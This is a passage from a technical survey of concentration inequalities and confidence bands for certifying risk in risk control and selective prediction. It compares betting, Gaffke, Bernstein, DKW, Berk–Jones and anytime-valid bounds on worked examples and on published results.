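Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas (2026), in *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data*, change the gambler's strategy. The betting bound is wider than necessary because Markov's inequality is exact only if the final wealth is either 0 or 1/δ, and ordinary strategies often end with other values. The new strategy steers the wealth towards those two values. Before each bet, the gambler computes the probability, given the losses so far, that an ordinary normal test will reject R after all n losses. She sizes her bet so that her wealth, as a share of 1/δ, follows this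 probability, starting at δ and ending near 0 or 1. The normal distribution only determines the bet sizes, so the guarantee doesn't require the losses to be close to normal.

The other method is older and involves no betting. Gaffke proposed it in 2005 without proving it valid, and Vlassis and Thomas supplied the proof in 2026. For an upper bound, the method adds one imaginary loss of 1 to the n observed losses. It then draws random weights for the n + 1 values, uniformly from all sets of non-negative weights that sum to 1, and computes the weighted average. The bound is the 1 − δ quantile of the averages over many such draws. A numerical formula can replace the random draws.

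Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaffke's confidence interval for the mean of bounded data is inadmissible* that the width of Gaffke's interval approaches that of the normal approximation for independent, identically distributed losses. For binary losses, the method reproduces the exact binomial bound. For a sample in which every loss is 0.05, their formula gives a bound of 0.0528, the lowest a valid bound can be for that sample. "Inadmissible" means that another valid rule is never worse and sometimes better. The paper proves this for three or more observations, but the improvement affects only exceptional cases, so it doesn't yet provide a generally tighter interval.

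Gaffke's bound requires independent losses, while the betting bounds only require that each loss has the same expected value given the earlier ones. *Combining e-values using demi-supermartingales* (2026) gives another interval, SymPol, for the mean of bounded variables. Ming and colleagues prove that Gaffke's interval always lies inside SymPol's, but SymPol remains valid under some forms of dependence.

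| Certified level at n = 1,000, δ = 0.05, empirical risk 0.05 | Binary loss | General bounded loss (0 or 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | 0.089 | 0.089 |
| Relative entropy | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 0.066 | 0.066 |
| Empirical Bernstein (Maurer and Pontil) | 0.077 | 0.063 |
| Betting, as in Bates and colleagues | about 0.07 | about 0.054 |
| Gaffke | 0.063 (the exact bound) | about 0.054 |

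### Simulated losses

In 2021, Bates and colleagues compared the older bounds on simulated losses with means of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. Some losses were binary, and others were drawn from beta distributions and could take any value between 0 and 1. They used sample sizes from 100 to 10,000 and repeated each setting a million times. The betting bound had the smallest median gap from the true mean for every beta distribution, and was about level with Hoeffding–Bentkus for binary losses. When the mean was small, the normal approximation often exceeded the permitted 10% failure rate unless the sample was large.

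They recommended the betting bound for every non-binary bounded loss. The documentation of MAPIE, an open-source Python library for risk control, repeats this advice. MAPIE's *Risk Control* page also lists the simple Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds, and it uses Hoeffding–Bentkus for the tests in Learn then Test.

Gaffke's method and the new betting strategy do better than the betting bound that did best in 2021, at least in simulations. Ming and colleagues found Gaffke's interval the shortest of five on all five distributions they tried, though each result averages only five repetitions. A larger experiment compared it with an interval by Austern and Mackey whose width also approaches that of the normal approximation. For losses concentrated around 0.5 with a variance of about 0.006, the average width at n = 1,000 was 0.011 for Gaffke's interval and 0.037 for Austern and Mackey's.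 The normal approximation gives about 0.010.

Martinez-Taboada and Ramdas tested 99% intervals on nine distributions, with sample sizes of up to a million. Their interval was narrower than that of STaR-Bets, the best earlier betting strategy, on all nine once the sample was large enough. It was also generally narrower than Gaffke's interval on the three distributions with low variance, but on the other six it was often wider in small samples and nearly the same width in large ones. Variance is usually low in risk control, which favours the new strategy, but either method should be adequate for a user with a thousand independent calibration points.

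### Selective prediction with a binary loss

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and passes other requests to a person or a more expensive model. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* applied nine methods to a classifier of requests to a digital assistant. The loss is 1 if the system answers and is wrong. The methods shown here all test thresholds in order, starting with the most cautious, so they differ only in the pointwise bound. The figures show the share of test requests the system could answer under each certificate, on the MASSIVE dataset with 549 calibration points and δ = 0.1.

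| Bound | α = 0.01 | α = 0.02 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | none | none | 51.5% | 94.0% |
| Empirical Bernstein | none | 6.0% | 67.3% | 94.0% |
| Betting | 6.0% | 62.7% | 83.9% | 96.0% |
| Exact binomial | 48.5% | 59.1% | 83.9% | 100.0% |

The paper describes the betting bound as the tightest of these and provably tighter than the exact binomial bound. Its own results contradict this at α = 0.01 and α = 0.10. The large difference at α = 0.01 probably arises because the paper caps bets at 1/2. With 549 points, the exact bound certifies 0.01 even if the system makes two errors. With capped bets, the betting bound's wealth can reach the required 10 if there are no errors, but only about 8 if there is one. The results come from one split of one dataset, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

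With fewer calibration points, a bound that estimates the variance can be looser than one that ignores it. On a dataset with 134 points and α = 0.20, the system could answer 26.0% of requests under Hoeffding's bound but only 23.3% under empirical Bernstein. The exact bound allowed 32.9% and the betting bound 41.1%.

### When empirical Bernstein is looser than Hoeffding

Kotte derived the exact condition for this reversal. With L = ln(2/δ), the empirical Bernstein bound is at most as large as Hoeffding's if and only if

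sample variance ≤ (n/(2L)) · ( √(L/(2n)) − 7L/(3(n − 1)) )²,

provided the difference in brackets is positive. If it is not, empirical Bernstein is looser even when the sample variance is 0. At δ = 0.1 this is the case for every n below 35, and at n = 100 the variance has to be below 0.045. In the running example the limit is 0.16, and both systems are well below it.

Kotte's version of Hoeffding's bound uses ln(2/δ), so it is slightly wider than a one-sided guarantee requires. Comparing against the version with ln(1/δ) lowers the limit in the running example to 0.12. This limit approaches 0.20 as n grows, while Kotte's approaches 1/4.

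The study then checked how often the condition held for real language-model outputs, using six open-weight models, eight datasets and six confidence scores, with δ = 0.1. A candidate set consists of all calibration outputs whose confidence exceeds a given threshold, provided there are at least 20. The condition held for 99.6% of the sets that Hoeffding's bound could certify, but only 40.7% of all candidate sets. The first rate is higher because Hoeffding's bound can certify only fairly large sets with a low average loss, and a low average loss implies a low variance. Many of the other sets are small or full of errors.

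Among 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target α, with α at most 0.20, Hoeffding's bound certified 51, empirical Bernstein 72 and betting 80. Most of the gain came from the 88 combinations with a variance below 0.1, where the counts were 47, 65 and 72. No bound certified more than 8 of the other 628, mainly because the models' error rates were far above the targets. Across five random splits of the data, empirical Bernstein certified every combination that Hoeffding's bound did, and betting certified every combination that empirical Bernstein did.

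Looser targets change the ranking of the bounds. At α = 0.30, Hoeffding's bound certified 42 of 179 combinations, betting 41 and empirical Bernstein 35. At α = 0.40, the counts were 57, 55 and 48. A loose target admits sets with a high average loss and hence a high variance, for which the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound outweighs its gain from adapting to the variance. Kotte calculates that, with n = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this can happen only when α is above about 0.24, which is more than most users of risk control would accept.

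Kotte also shows that Hoeffding–Bentkus is never looser than Hoeffding's bound, whatever the variance. So a user with a loose target has no reason to choose Hoeffding's bound over Hoeffding–Bentkus, except that Hoeffding's is easier to compute by hand.

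## What has been proved for binary losses at all thresholds at once?

The exact binomial bound certifies a risk of 0.063 for the binary system in the running example, provided the user fixed the threshold before seeing the calibration data. A user who chooses the threshold afterwards needs a bound that holds at every threshold. The risk curve of a monotone binary loss is a distribution function, and statisticians had worked for decades on bounding distribution functions at every point before anyone used such bounds in risk control.

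### One number per photograph

Take a photograph of a dog, a train and a chair, and suppose the classifier gives these labels scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. It reports every label whose score exceeds 1 − t, so the list is complete once 1 − t falls below 0.2. The binary loss is therefore 1 for every t up to 0.8 and 0 for every larger t. Only the lowest score among the true labels matters. Call it S. Then

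loss at t = 1 if S ≤ 1 − t, and 0 otherwise.

The risk is L(t) = P(S ≤ 1 − t) = F(1 − t), where F is the distribution function of S. The empirical risk is the share of calibration points with S ≤ 1 − t, which is the empirical distribution function at 1 − t.

On any one example, a monotone binary loss can change only once, from 1 to 0, so the threshold where it changes describes it completely. Nguyen and colleagues point out that earlier uniform bounds on empirical distribution functions are bounds for binary losses. So the question is how far an empirical distribution function can be from the true one.

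### A margin that is the same everywhere

Dvoretzky, Kiefer and Wolfowitz answered it in 1956, up to an unspecified constant. Reeve (2024), in *A short proof of the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart inequality*, recounts what followed. Birnbaum and McCarty conjectured the best constant in 1958, and Massart proved the conjecture in 1990 for failure probabilities up to 1/2. Reeve's own proof removes that restriction. With Massart's constant, the DKW inequality for both directions of error is

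P( |empirical risk − L(t)| > ε for some t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

A certificate only has to guard against an empirical risk that is too low, and for one direction the factor 2 disappears. With probability at least 1 − δ,

L(t) ≤ empirical risk + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ) for all t simultaneously.

The uniform bound has exactly Hoeffding's margin, 0.039 in the running example. A union bound over 500 thresholds would widen that margin by a factor of 1.75, whereas the uniform bound covers infinitely many thresholds without widening it. This is possible because Hoeffding's inequality has slack at any single threshold. Where the risk is 1/2, the margin is about 2.45 standard deviations of the empirical risk, and a normal variable exceeds that with probability 0.7%, far below the permitted 5%. The uniform bound uses this slack to cover the other thresholds. Smirnov showed in 1944 that exp(−2nε²) is the limiting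 probability of a one-sided failure somewhere on the curve, so nobody can improve the constant.

The drawback is that the margin is the same at every threshold. It has to be wide enough for thresholds where the risk is near 1/2 and the variance is largest, and users of risk control rarely want those thresholds.

| Risk at the threshold | Standard deviation of the empirical risk, n = 1,000 | DKW margin (0.0387) in standard deviations |
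|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0158 | 2.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.0069 | 5.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.0031 | 12 |
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 39 |

### A margin that follows the standard deviation

Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *On a variance dependent Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, proved that the margin can shrink with the variance and still hold everywhere. Write σ²(t) = L(t)(1 − L(t)) for the variance of the loss at t. There are two constants, c₀ and c₁, which are the same for every distribution and every sample size. For every

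Δ ≥ c₀ log log n / n,

with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−c₁Δn),

|empirical risk − L(t)| ≤ σ(t)√Δ at every t with σ²(t) ≥ Δ.

Here log log n is the natural logarithm of the natural logarithm of n. The user is free to choose Δ above the minimum: a larger Δ gives a wider margin that fails less often. For a failure probability of δ, set 2 exp(−c₁Δn) equal to δ. If the resulting Δ is large enough to be allowed, the margin is

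σ(t) · √( ln(2/δ) / (c₁n) ).

Apart from the constants, this is the variance term of Bernstein's inequality, valid at once for all thresholds with σ²(t) ≥ Δ. In the same notation, the DKW inequality has a margin of √Δ, so the new theorem multiplies it by σ(t). We can compare the margins at different thresholds without knowing the constants. The margin at a risk of 0.05 is 44% of the margin at a risk of 1/2. It falls to 20% at a risk of 0.01 and 6% at 0.001, as long as n is large enough for σ²(t) ≥ Δ to hold there.

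That condition excludes thresholds at which the sample is likely to contain only a handful of errors. A corollary covers them too. With the same kind of probability,

|empirical risk − L(t)| ≤ Δ + σ(t)√Δ at every t.

The extra Δ plays the same role as the range term in Bernstein's inequality. The proof of the corollary uses only monotonicity. Let t₀ be the threshold on the low-risk side at which σ²(t₀) = Δ. The risk and the empirical risk are both of order Δ at t₀, and neither is larger at any more cautious threshold, so their difference there is at most of order Δ.

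Bartl and Mendelson also cover very rare errors. At a risk of 0.0001, a sample of 1,000 usually contains no errors and occasionally one. The empirical risk is then 0 or 0.001, and neither is close to the true risk in relative terms. When σ²(t) is below Δ/10, the gap between the empirical and true risk is at most a constant times Δ/log(Δ/σ²(t)), which falls only slowly as the risk falls. Once σ²(t) is below about exp(−Δn)/(10n), the sample almost certainly contains no errors, so the gap equals the risk itself. Lower bounds of the same order show that these rates are correct.

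### How the proof works

The proof considers only thresholds with a risk of at most 1/2, because the other half of the curve is a mirror image. It also assumes that S has a continuous distribution, which simplifies the presentation.

1. Cut the curve into slices. The first contains the thresholds with risk between 1/4 and 1/2, the next those between 1/8 and 1/4, and so on down to a risk of about Δ. A risk of 0.05 is in the slice from 1/32 to 1/16. Within a slice the variance changes by at most a factor of 2, so little is lost by using the largest variance throughout. Write p for the highest risk in a slice.

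2. Symmetrise. This standard device replaces the unknown risk with the empirical risk of a second, imaginary sample. Swapping a calibration point with its counterpart in the second sample leaves all probabilities unchanged, so we may toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap. After this step the unknown risk has disappeared. The expected largest error in the slice is at most 2/n times the expected largest value of |ε₁ℓ₁(t) + … + εₙℓₙ(t)|, where ℓᵢ(t) is the loss on point i and each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

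3. Use the order of the errors. Sort the calibration points by S. As t falls, points turn into errors one at a time in this order, and none ever turns back. The sum at any threshold is therefore ε₁ + … + ε_j for some j, after renumbering. This is the position after j steps of a random walk that moves one unit up or down at each step. If the slice contains at most N errors at any threshold, its largest sum is the furthest the walk gets from zero in N steps. Lévy's maximal inequality says that this distance is on average at most twice the expected final distance, which is at most √N. On average N is at most np, so the expected largest error in the slice is at most 4√(p/n).

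4. Move from the average to a high probability. Talagrand's inequality does for the largest error in a family what Bernstein's does for the error at one threshold. With probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−λ), the largest error in the slice is at most a constant times

   4√(p/n) + √(pλ/n) + λ/n.

With λ = 2Δn, all three terms are at most a constant times √(pΔ), because p is at least Δ in every slice and Δ is at least of order 1/n. This bound is σ(t)√Δ up to another constant.

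5. Combine the slices. There are about log₂(1/Δ) of them, and each fails with probability at most 2 exp(−2Δn). By the union bound, the chance that any of them fails is at most 2 exp(−Δn), provided that exp(Δn) is at least the number of slices.

The third step's bound, 4√(p/n), is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation at the top of the slice, and it doesn't grow with the number of thresholds. A union bound over all the distinct error patterns in the sample would have added a factor of about √(log n). The step works only for losses that jump from 1 to 0, because otherwise the sum is not a simple random walk.

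### Why log log n cannot be removed

The term log log n comes from the last step. Covering risks from 1/2 down to about 1/n by repeated halving takes about log₂ n slices, or ten for n = 1,000. A union bound over k events adds a log k term, which becomes log log n when k is of order log n. This term grows slowly, from 1.9 at a thousand calibration points to 2.6 at a million and 3.0 at a billion. The margin depends on its square root, which increases by only 17% from a thousand points to a million.

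Bartl and Mendelson show that no proof can avoid a log log n factor, even though the union bound looks wasteful because errors in neighbouring slices are related. If a theorem of the same form holds for all Δ above some minimum Δₙ, then for large n, Δₙ is at least a constant times log log n / n, whatever constants appear in the margin and the probability. For a single threshold fixed in advance, Bernstein's inequality only needs Δ to be of order 1/n, so the extra factor comes from covering all thresholds at once.

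A margin of a fixed number of standard deviations could hold at every threshold only if the largest ratio of the error to its standard deviation, σ(t)/√n, stayed bounded as n grows. Symmetrisation turns these ratios into |ε₁ + … + ε_j|/√j, the distance of the random walk from zero after j steps divided by its typical distance.

We can check the walk after 10 steps, 100, 1,000 and so on. Between steps 100 and 1,000 the walk takes nine times as many steps as it had taken before, so its position at step 1,000 depends only weakly on its position at step 100. The ratios at these checkpoints are therefore almost independent and almost normal, and the number of checkpoints up to step n is proportional to log n. The largest of k independent standard normal variables is about √(2 log k), so the largest ratio is about √(2 log log n), and some threshold will have an error of about that many standard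 deviations.

The law of the iterated logarithm, the classical theorem about this behaviour, states that an endless random walk keeps returning to distances of about √(2j log log j) after j steps, and that in the long run it does not exceed them by any fixed percentage. This is not quite enough for the lower bound, which concerns the largest ratio in the first n steps and so requires log log n, whereas the law uses log log j at the current step. Bartl and Mendelson therefore prove the required version directly. The ℓ-th checkpoint produces a large enough jump with probability at least a positive constant multiple of 1/ℓ. Since the sum of 1/ℓ diverges, a long enough run of checkpoints contains such a jump with probability close to 1.

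The DKW inequality avoids this problem because it doesn't divide by σ(t). An error of three standard deviations at a risk of 0.001 is tiny in absolute terms, well within the margin needed for a risk of 1/2.

When δ ≤ 2/(ln n)^(c₀c₁), the value of Δ that gives failure probability δ already exceeds the minimum, so the log log n term disappears from the formula, although the constants may still be worse than Bernstein's. The term is also avoided if the error only needs to be at most σ²(t)/4, which keeps the empirical risk within a fixed percentage of the true risk. The theorem then holds for every Δ ≥ 1/n, because the slices with higher risk fail with much smaller probability than the last one, and the failure probabilities add up to at most a constant times that of the last slice.

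The theorem's failure probability is also optimal up to constants. For any single threshold with σ²(t) ≥ Δ, and Δ at least of order 1/n, an error larger than a constant times σ(t)√Δ occurs with probability at least 2 exp(−cΔn) for some constant c. A bound for all thresholds must fail at least as often as the best bound for any one of them, so this lower limit applies to the theorem too.

### Unspecified constants

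The theorem guarantees that the constants c₀ and c₁ exist but gives no values for them, so a user cannot compute a certificate from it for any actual sample.

Tracing them through the proof would not help much. In the slice that contains a risk of 0.05, the third step bounds the expected largest error by 4√(0.0625/1,000), or 0.032. The fourth step adds at least 0.015 at δ = 0.05, even if Talagrand's constant were 1 and the user cared about no other slice. The total already exceeds the DKW margin of 0.039. This slack doesn't affect the rate, which the proof was designed to find, but it makes the bound too loose for a certificate.

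*Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024) gives explicit constants for a version of the weaker result on relative error. For n ≥ 400 and Δ between 100/n and 1/4, the error is at most σ²(t)/2 wherever σ²(t) ≥ Δ, with probability at least 1 − 8 exp(−Δn/100). With 1,000 points, the bound on the failure probability is 66% even at the largest Δ. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.024 at a risk of 0.05, with δ = 0.05, takes about 10,700 points with this result and about 3,300 with the two-sided DKW inequality, even though DKW does not use the variance.

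The difficulty is specific to this line of proof, because Reeve obtains a bound of the same kind, also with a log log n term, by a different argument that gives every constant explicitly. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* (2025) describes other bands, much narrower than DKW's at both ends of the distribution function.

### When there is more than one ordered family

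So far the user has chosen a threshold for one fixed score. The user might also choose the score, for example by picking weights that combine the outputs of d models into a single number. For each set of weights, the calibration points become errors in a fixed order as the threshold moves, but this order changes with the weights. The error patterns across all weights are therefore no longer nested, so they do not reduce to a single random walk.

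A variance-dependent bound may still hold, but with a larger margin. The weights can be treated as a direction in d-dimensional space, with the d outputs transformed to be uncorrelated and to have mean 0 and variance 1. Bartl and Mendelson (2023), in *Empirical approximation of the gaussian distribution in ℝᵈ*, quote an earlier result of Mendelson's that the margin Δ + σ(t)√Δ holds for all directions at once if Δ is at least a constant times (d/n) log(en/d). This lower limit on Δ depends on the number of dimensions instead of log log n.

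The bound should improve when only some of the directions are considered, and Bartl and Mendelson confirm this for normally distributed outputs. They replace d with Talagrand's γ₁ functional, which measures how spread out the chosen directions are, though this adds some logarithmic factors. γ₁ is of order d for the set of all directions, but only of order √d for the directions within 1/√d of a given one.

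The variance-dependent bound for normal outputs does not extend to other distributions in general, even very regular ones. In *A uniform Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality*, Bartl and Mendelson (2025) consider outputs that are independent and uniform on an interval. A bound of constant width, again depending on γ₁, still holds for these outputs. But the paper constructs a set of directions with bounded γ₁ and a threshold at which the variance is of order 1/√n in every direction. If the result for normal outputs carried over, the error at that threshold would be of order n^(−3/4), up to logarithmic factors. Instead, with probability at least 0.9, the largest error is of order n^(−1/2), as large as if the variance had not shrunk.

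The construction rescales the outputs to lie between −1 and 1 and counts a point as an error if its score is −1 or less. Each direction puts almost all its weight on the first output and a small weight of 1/√n on one other output, which is different for each direction. Only points whose first output is very close to −1 can be errors, and there are about √n/2 of them. Whether such a point counts as an error depends on the other output. Because there are exponentially many directions, one of them will by chance shift the scores of almost all these points the same way.

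In the paper's example, the sample shows too many errors, which would only make a certificate too cautious. A small change produces the dangerous case, in which the sample shows too few. If we instead choose a direction whose second output is high enough to keep all √n/2 points from being errors, the empirical risk is 0, while the true risk is about 1/(8√n). With n = 10,000, the user would see no errors when 12 or 13 were expected.

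Normal outputs avoid this because their density falls with the variance, so few points lie close enough to a low-risk threshold for a small tilt to move them across it. By contrast, a uniform density stays constant up to the edge. Bartl and Mendelson show that even the bound of constant width can fail when outputs can only be −1 or 1, because for every large n there is a set of directions with small γ₁ for which the largest error remains above a fixed constant.

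These failures occur only when a user searches a very large number of directions. In the example with n = 10,000, each direction has a probability of about 4 in a million of showing no errors, so a user would typically have to search hundreds of thousands of directions, or even millions, to find one that shows none. Someone comparing k scores can apply the theorem for one ordered family to each score with δ/k in place of δ, which adds only a term of order log k / n to Δ.

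Portier (2026), in *A uniform relative deviation inequality for VC-subgraph classes*, gives a bound with explicit constants that covers such cases directly. Let M be the largest number of different error patterns the family can produce on 2n points. With probability at least 1 − δ, every member of the family satisfies

risk − empirical risk ≤ √( 4 · risk · ln(3M/δ) / n ).

The risk appears on both sides, and solving for it gives an upper bound. Because the margin contains the square root of the risk, it narrows as the risk falls. One ordered family produces at most 2n + 1 patterns, so making the bound hold at all thresholds introduces log n instead of log log n. Using k families multiplies M by at most k. In the running example, the margin is 0.077 for one score and 0.088 for ten. The one-score margin is about twice the DKW margin at n = 1,000, but with more data Portier's bound becomes tighter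 at low risks.

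## Which of the binary bounds can be computed from data?

The Bartl–Mendelson theorem does not specify its constants, and the certificate it gives for the binary system depends heavily on them. If c₁, the constant in its failure probability, were 1/2, the margin would be 0.019, close to what Bernstein's inequality gives at a single threshold. If c₁ were 1/10, the margin would be 0.042, wider than the DKW margin of 0.039. If c₁ were 1/100, the theorem would not apply at a risk of 0.05, because Δ would exceed the variance there.

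Statisticians have other bands that also narrow at low risks, and a computer can work out their limits for the actual sample size.

### The Berk–Jones band

The relative-entropy bound at a single threshold rules out a risk R if n · kl(empirical risk, R) is above ln(1/δ). Berk and Jones proposed a test in 1979 that uses the largest value of this quantity over all thresholds, and Owen turned the test into a confidence band in 1995. *Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (Dümbgen and Wellner, 2014) describes the construction.

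1. Define the statistic B as the maximum over all thresholds of n · kl(empirical risk, risk). The risk is unknown, but the distribution of B does not depend on it. Replacing each score S by F(S) turns the scores into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1 without changing their order, so B stays the same. If the scores have ties, B can only be smaller.
2. Draw n uniform random numbers on a computer, calculate B, and repeat this many times. The value that B exceeds in a share δ of the runs is the critical value κ.
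3. At each threshold, the upper bound is the largest R for which n · kl(empirical risk, R) is at most κ.

All thresholds share the same κ, so the bound holds at all of them simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. The only approximation is the simulation error in κ. Dümbgen and Wellner used 40,000 runs for n = 500, which determines the failure probability to within about a tenth of a percentage point. *Inference for quantile-parametrized families via CDF confidence bands* points out that the limits at the ordered data points are deterministic, so a user can tabulate them before seeing any data.

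Since n · kl is roughly half the squared error in standard deviations, a constant κ allows the same number of standard deviations everywhere, √(2κ). With γ = κ/n, the distance from the empirical risk to either limit is roughly at most

√(2γσ²(t)) + γ.

This has the form of Bernstein's inequality, with κ in place of ln(1/δ) and a range term three times as large. For large n, κ grows like log log n.

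Dümbgen and Wellner's simulations for n = 500 and δ = 0.05 gave κ = 5.66. Their growth formula adds about 0.13 between 500 and 1,000 points, which suggests a κ of about 5.8 for the running example. The certified level is then 0.077, with a margin of 0.027. The DKW inequality gives a level of 0.089, with a margin of 0.039. The comparison slightly favours DKW, because this κ accounts for errors in both directions and the DKW margin accounts for only one. The two-sided DKW margin is 0.043.

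At a threshold where the sample contains no errors, the Berk–Jones bound is 0.0058. Dümbgen and Wellner adapt an argument by Bahadur and Savage to show that no valid band can have a much lower upper limit there. The probability that a valid band's upper limit is below c/n at such a threshold is at most about e^c · δ, so with 1,000 points the limit can be below 0.001 in at most about 14% of samples.

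### Less width in the middle

The Berk–Jones band is too wide where the risk is near 1/2. It needs √(2κ), or about 3.4, standard deviations at every threshold, and this number slowly grows with n. The DKW band needs only about 2.7 in the middle, even in its two-sided form. Dümbgen and Wellner combine the advantages of the two by subtracting an allowance from n · kl before taking the maximum. The allowance at risk R is

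C(R) + νD(R), where C(R) = ln ln( e / (4R(1 − R)) ) and D(R) = ln(1 + C(R)²),

and ν is a constant slightly above 1. With ν = 1.1 the allowance is 0 at a risk of 1/2, 1.7 at 0.05 and 3.5 at 0.001. It grows at the rate at which the law of the iterated logarithm makes large standardised errors more common towards the ends. What remains has a stable distribution as n grows, so its critical value no longer increases with log log n. At n = 500 the critical value is 4.25.

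From the published critical values we can calculate how far each upper limit lies above the empirical risk.

| Empirical risk, n = 500, δ = 0.05 (two-sided) | Fixed width | Berk–Jones | Dümbgen–Wellner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.060 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.023 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.060 | 0.040 | 0.043 |
| 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.075 | 0.066 |

In theory, for large n the new band is at least as good as Berk–Jones everywhere and much better in the middle. Dümbgen and Wellner admit that being at least as good everywhere "requires huge sample sizes to materialize". Up to n = 10,000, they found their band 1.5 to 2 times as wide as Berk–Jones at the very end. For the low risks that matter in risk control, Berk–Jones is the better choice at these sample sizes.

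Another option is to make the band fail equally often at every data point. If the scores have a continuous distribution, then F at the i-th smallest score follows a beta distribution with parameters i and n + 1 − i, whatever F is. Learned-Miller and DeStefano take an interval from each beta distribution and widen them all to a common level at which they hold simultaneously. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, found this level with a single round of simulation, whereas the original method needed a new round for every guess at the level. They use the bands to compare how well language models perform after different amounts of tuning, and their free Python library, opda, computes the bands.

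### Bounds for part of the risk curve

Few users need a certificate at every risk from 0 to 1. Blanchard and Voráček (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Local Glivenko-Cantelli*, prove a DKW inequality for an interval of thresholds. Let V be the largest variance of the loss on the interval. For every x ≥ 0,

P( |empirical risk − L(t)| > x√(V/n) somewhere on the interval ) ≤ c₁ exp( −c₂ · min(x², x√(nV)) ).

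The margin is constant within the interval but shrinks with V, and it has no log log n term. The constants c₁ and c₂ are again unspecified and are unrelated to those in the Bartl–Mendelson theorem. Blanchard and Voráček mention an exact formula for the same probability, which Maillard published in 2021 and a computer can evaluate.

A lemma of Dümbgen and Wellner is more useful, because its constants are explicit. Take two risks whose log-odds, ln(R/(1 − R)), differ by c. The probability that n · kl(empirical risk, risk) exceeds η anywhere between them is at most

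2 exp( −e^(−c) · η ).

At c = 0, this is the relative-entropy bound for a single threshold, in both directions. Covering a stretch of length c multiplies the required η by e^c.

The following calculation is not in the paper, but it uses only this lemma and a union bound. If we cut a range of risks into m slices of equal length c in log-odds, the bounds for all slices hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ when η = e^c · ln(2m/δ). For risks from 0.0082 to 0.5, 34 slices give η = 8.3, and the certified level in the running example is 0.083. Lower risks need no slice, since the upper bound is above 0.0082 even when the sample contains no errors. Risks above 1/2 need none either, if the user replaces the bound by 1 wherever it reaches 1/2. This certificate is valid at all thresholds, requires no simulation, and is tighter than DKW's 0.089.

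A user who decides in advance that only levels between 0.04 and 0.09 matter needs just five slices. Then η is 6.3 and the certified level is 0.078, almost the same as with the simulated Berk–Jones band. The user must report 0.04 wherever the bound is below 0.04, and 1 wherever it is 0.09 or higher.

### Choosing the coverage level after seeing the data

A prediction set covers an example if it contains the true label. Suppose each possible label has a score measuring how poorly it fits the example, and the set contains every label that scores at most q. The probability of coverage is then the distribution function of the true label's score, evaluated at q. Sarkar and Kuchibhotla (2023), in *Post-selection Inference for Conformal Prediction*, use this identity to turn any band for a distribution function into a family of prediction sets.

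1. Train the model and fix the score on one part of the data.
2. Calculate the true labels' scores on the calibration points, and from them a lower limit ℓ(q) on the distribution function that holds for all q together with probability 1 − δ.
3. For each miss rate α, choose a cutoff q with ℓ(q) ≥ 1 − α, and use the prediction sets with that cutoff.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is at least 1 − α for every α simultaneously. An analyst can therefore compare the average set size at 95%, 90% and 80% coverage before picking a level.

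This freedom reduces the number of misses the analyst can allow, by an amount that depends on the band. Suppose the analyst has 1,000 calibration points, sets δ = 0.05 and wants to certify a miss rate of 5%. If the analyst had fixed 5% in advance, the exact binomial bound would allow 38 misses in the calibration sample. The Berk–Jones band allows 28, and the DKW band allows 11. For a miss rate of 1%, the exact bound would allow four misses and the Berk–Jones band allows one, while the DKW band cannot certify this level even with no misses.

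Sarkar and Kuchibhotla measure the same cost by the probability that the guarantee fails at one particular α. For the two-sided DKW band and α up to 1/2, they show that it is at most

(δ/2)^( 1/(4α(1 − α)) ).

At α = 1/2 this probability is δ/2, but at α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 it is below one in 200 million. They conclude that the Dümbgen–Wellner band suits the usual high coverage levels better, because its failure probability there is closer to δ. They use a later version of that band than the one in the table above.

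The level may depend on the calibration data, but the guarantee is weaker if the level also depends on the new example. A physician who relaxes the level from 1% to 2% only for patients with long lists of diagnoses may miss more than 2% of the diagnoses in that group. The sets are nested, so the miss rate across all patients is still at most 2%, the loosest level in use.

### Bands that hold at every sample size

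All of these bands assume that n is fixed in advance. A user who keeps labelling examples until the certificate is good enough needs an anytime-valid band. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, give two. The first has the same width at every threshold. At δ = 0.05 its margin is

0.85 · √( (ln ln(en) + 8.12) / n ),

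or 0.086 at n = 1,000, twice the two-sided DKW margin. The proof divides the sample sizes into periods that grow exponentially, bounds the largest error within each period, and adds up the failure probabilities.

Their second band adapts to the variance. Within each period, the proof also places a grid on the risks, evenly spaced in log-odds and finer in later periods. At each grid point, a nonnegative supermartingale gives a Bernstein-type bound that holds throughout the period, and monotonicity extends it to the risks in between. The main terms of the margin are 1.5√(σ²ℓ/n) and 0.81ℓ/n, where ℓ takes the place of ln(1/δ). At a risk of 0.05 and n = 1,000, ℓ is 16.5. Of this, 2.8 comes from covering all sample sizes, 6.4 from covering all risks, and 7.3 from δ and the constants of the proof.

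For the running example, the second band certifies 0.135, about the same as the first. Adapting to the variance hardly helps at this sample size because ℓ is so large. With 100,000 points and the same empirical risk, the margin is 0.0056 for the second band and 0.0088 for the first.

In *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions*, Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026) replace the fixed grid with one built from the data. The earlier scores divide the line into intervals, and each new score splits the interval it falls in. For a given threshold, let N be the number of times the interval containing it has been split so far. N is also the number of comparisons needed to find the threshold in a binary search tree built from the scores.

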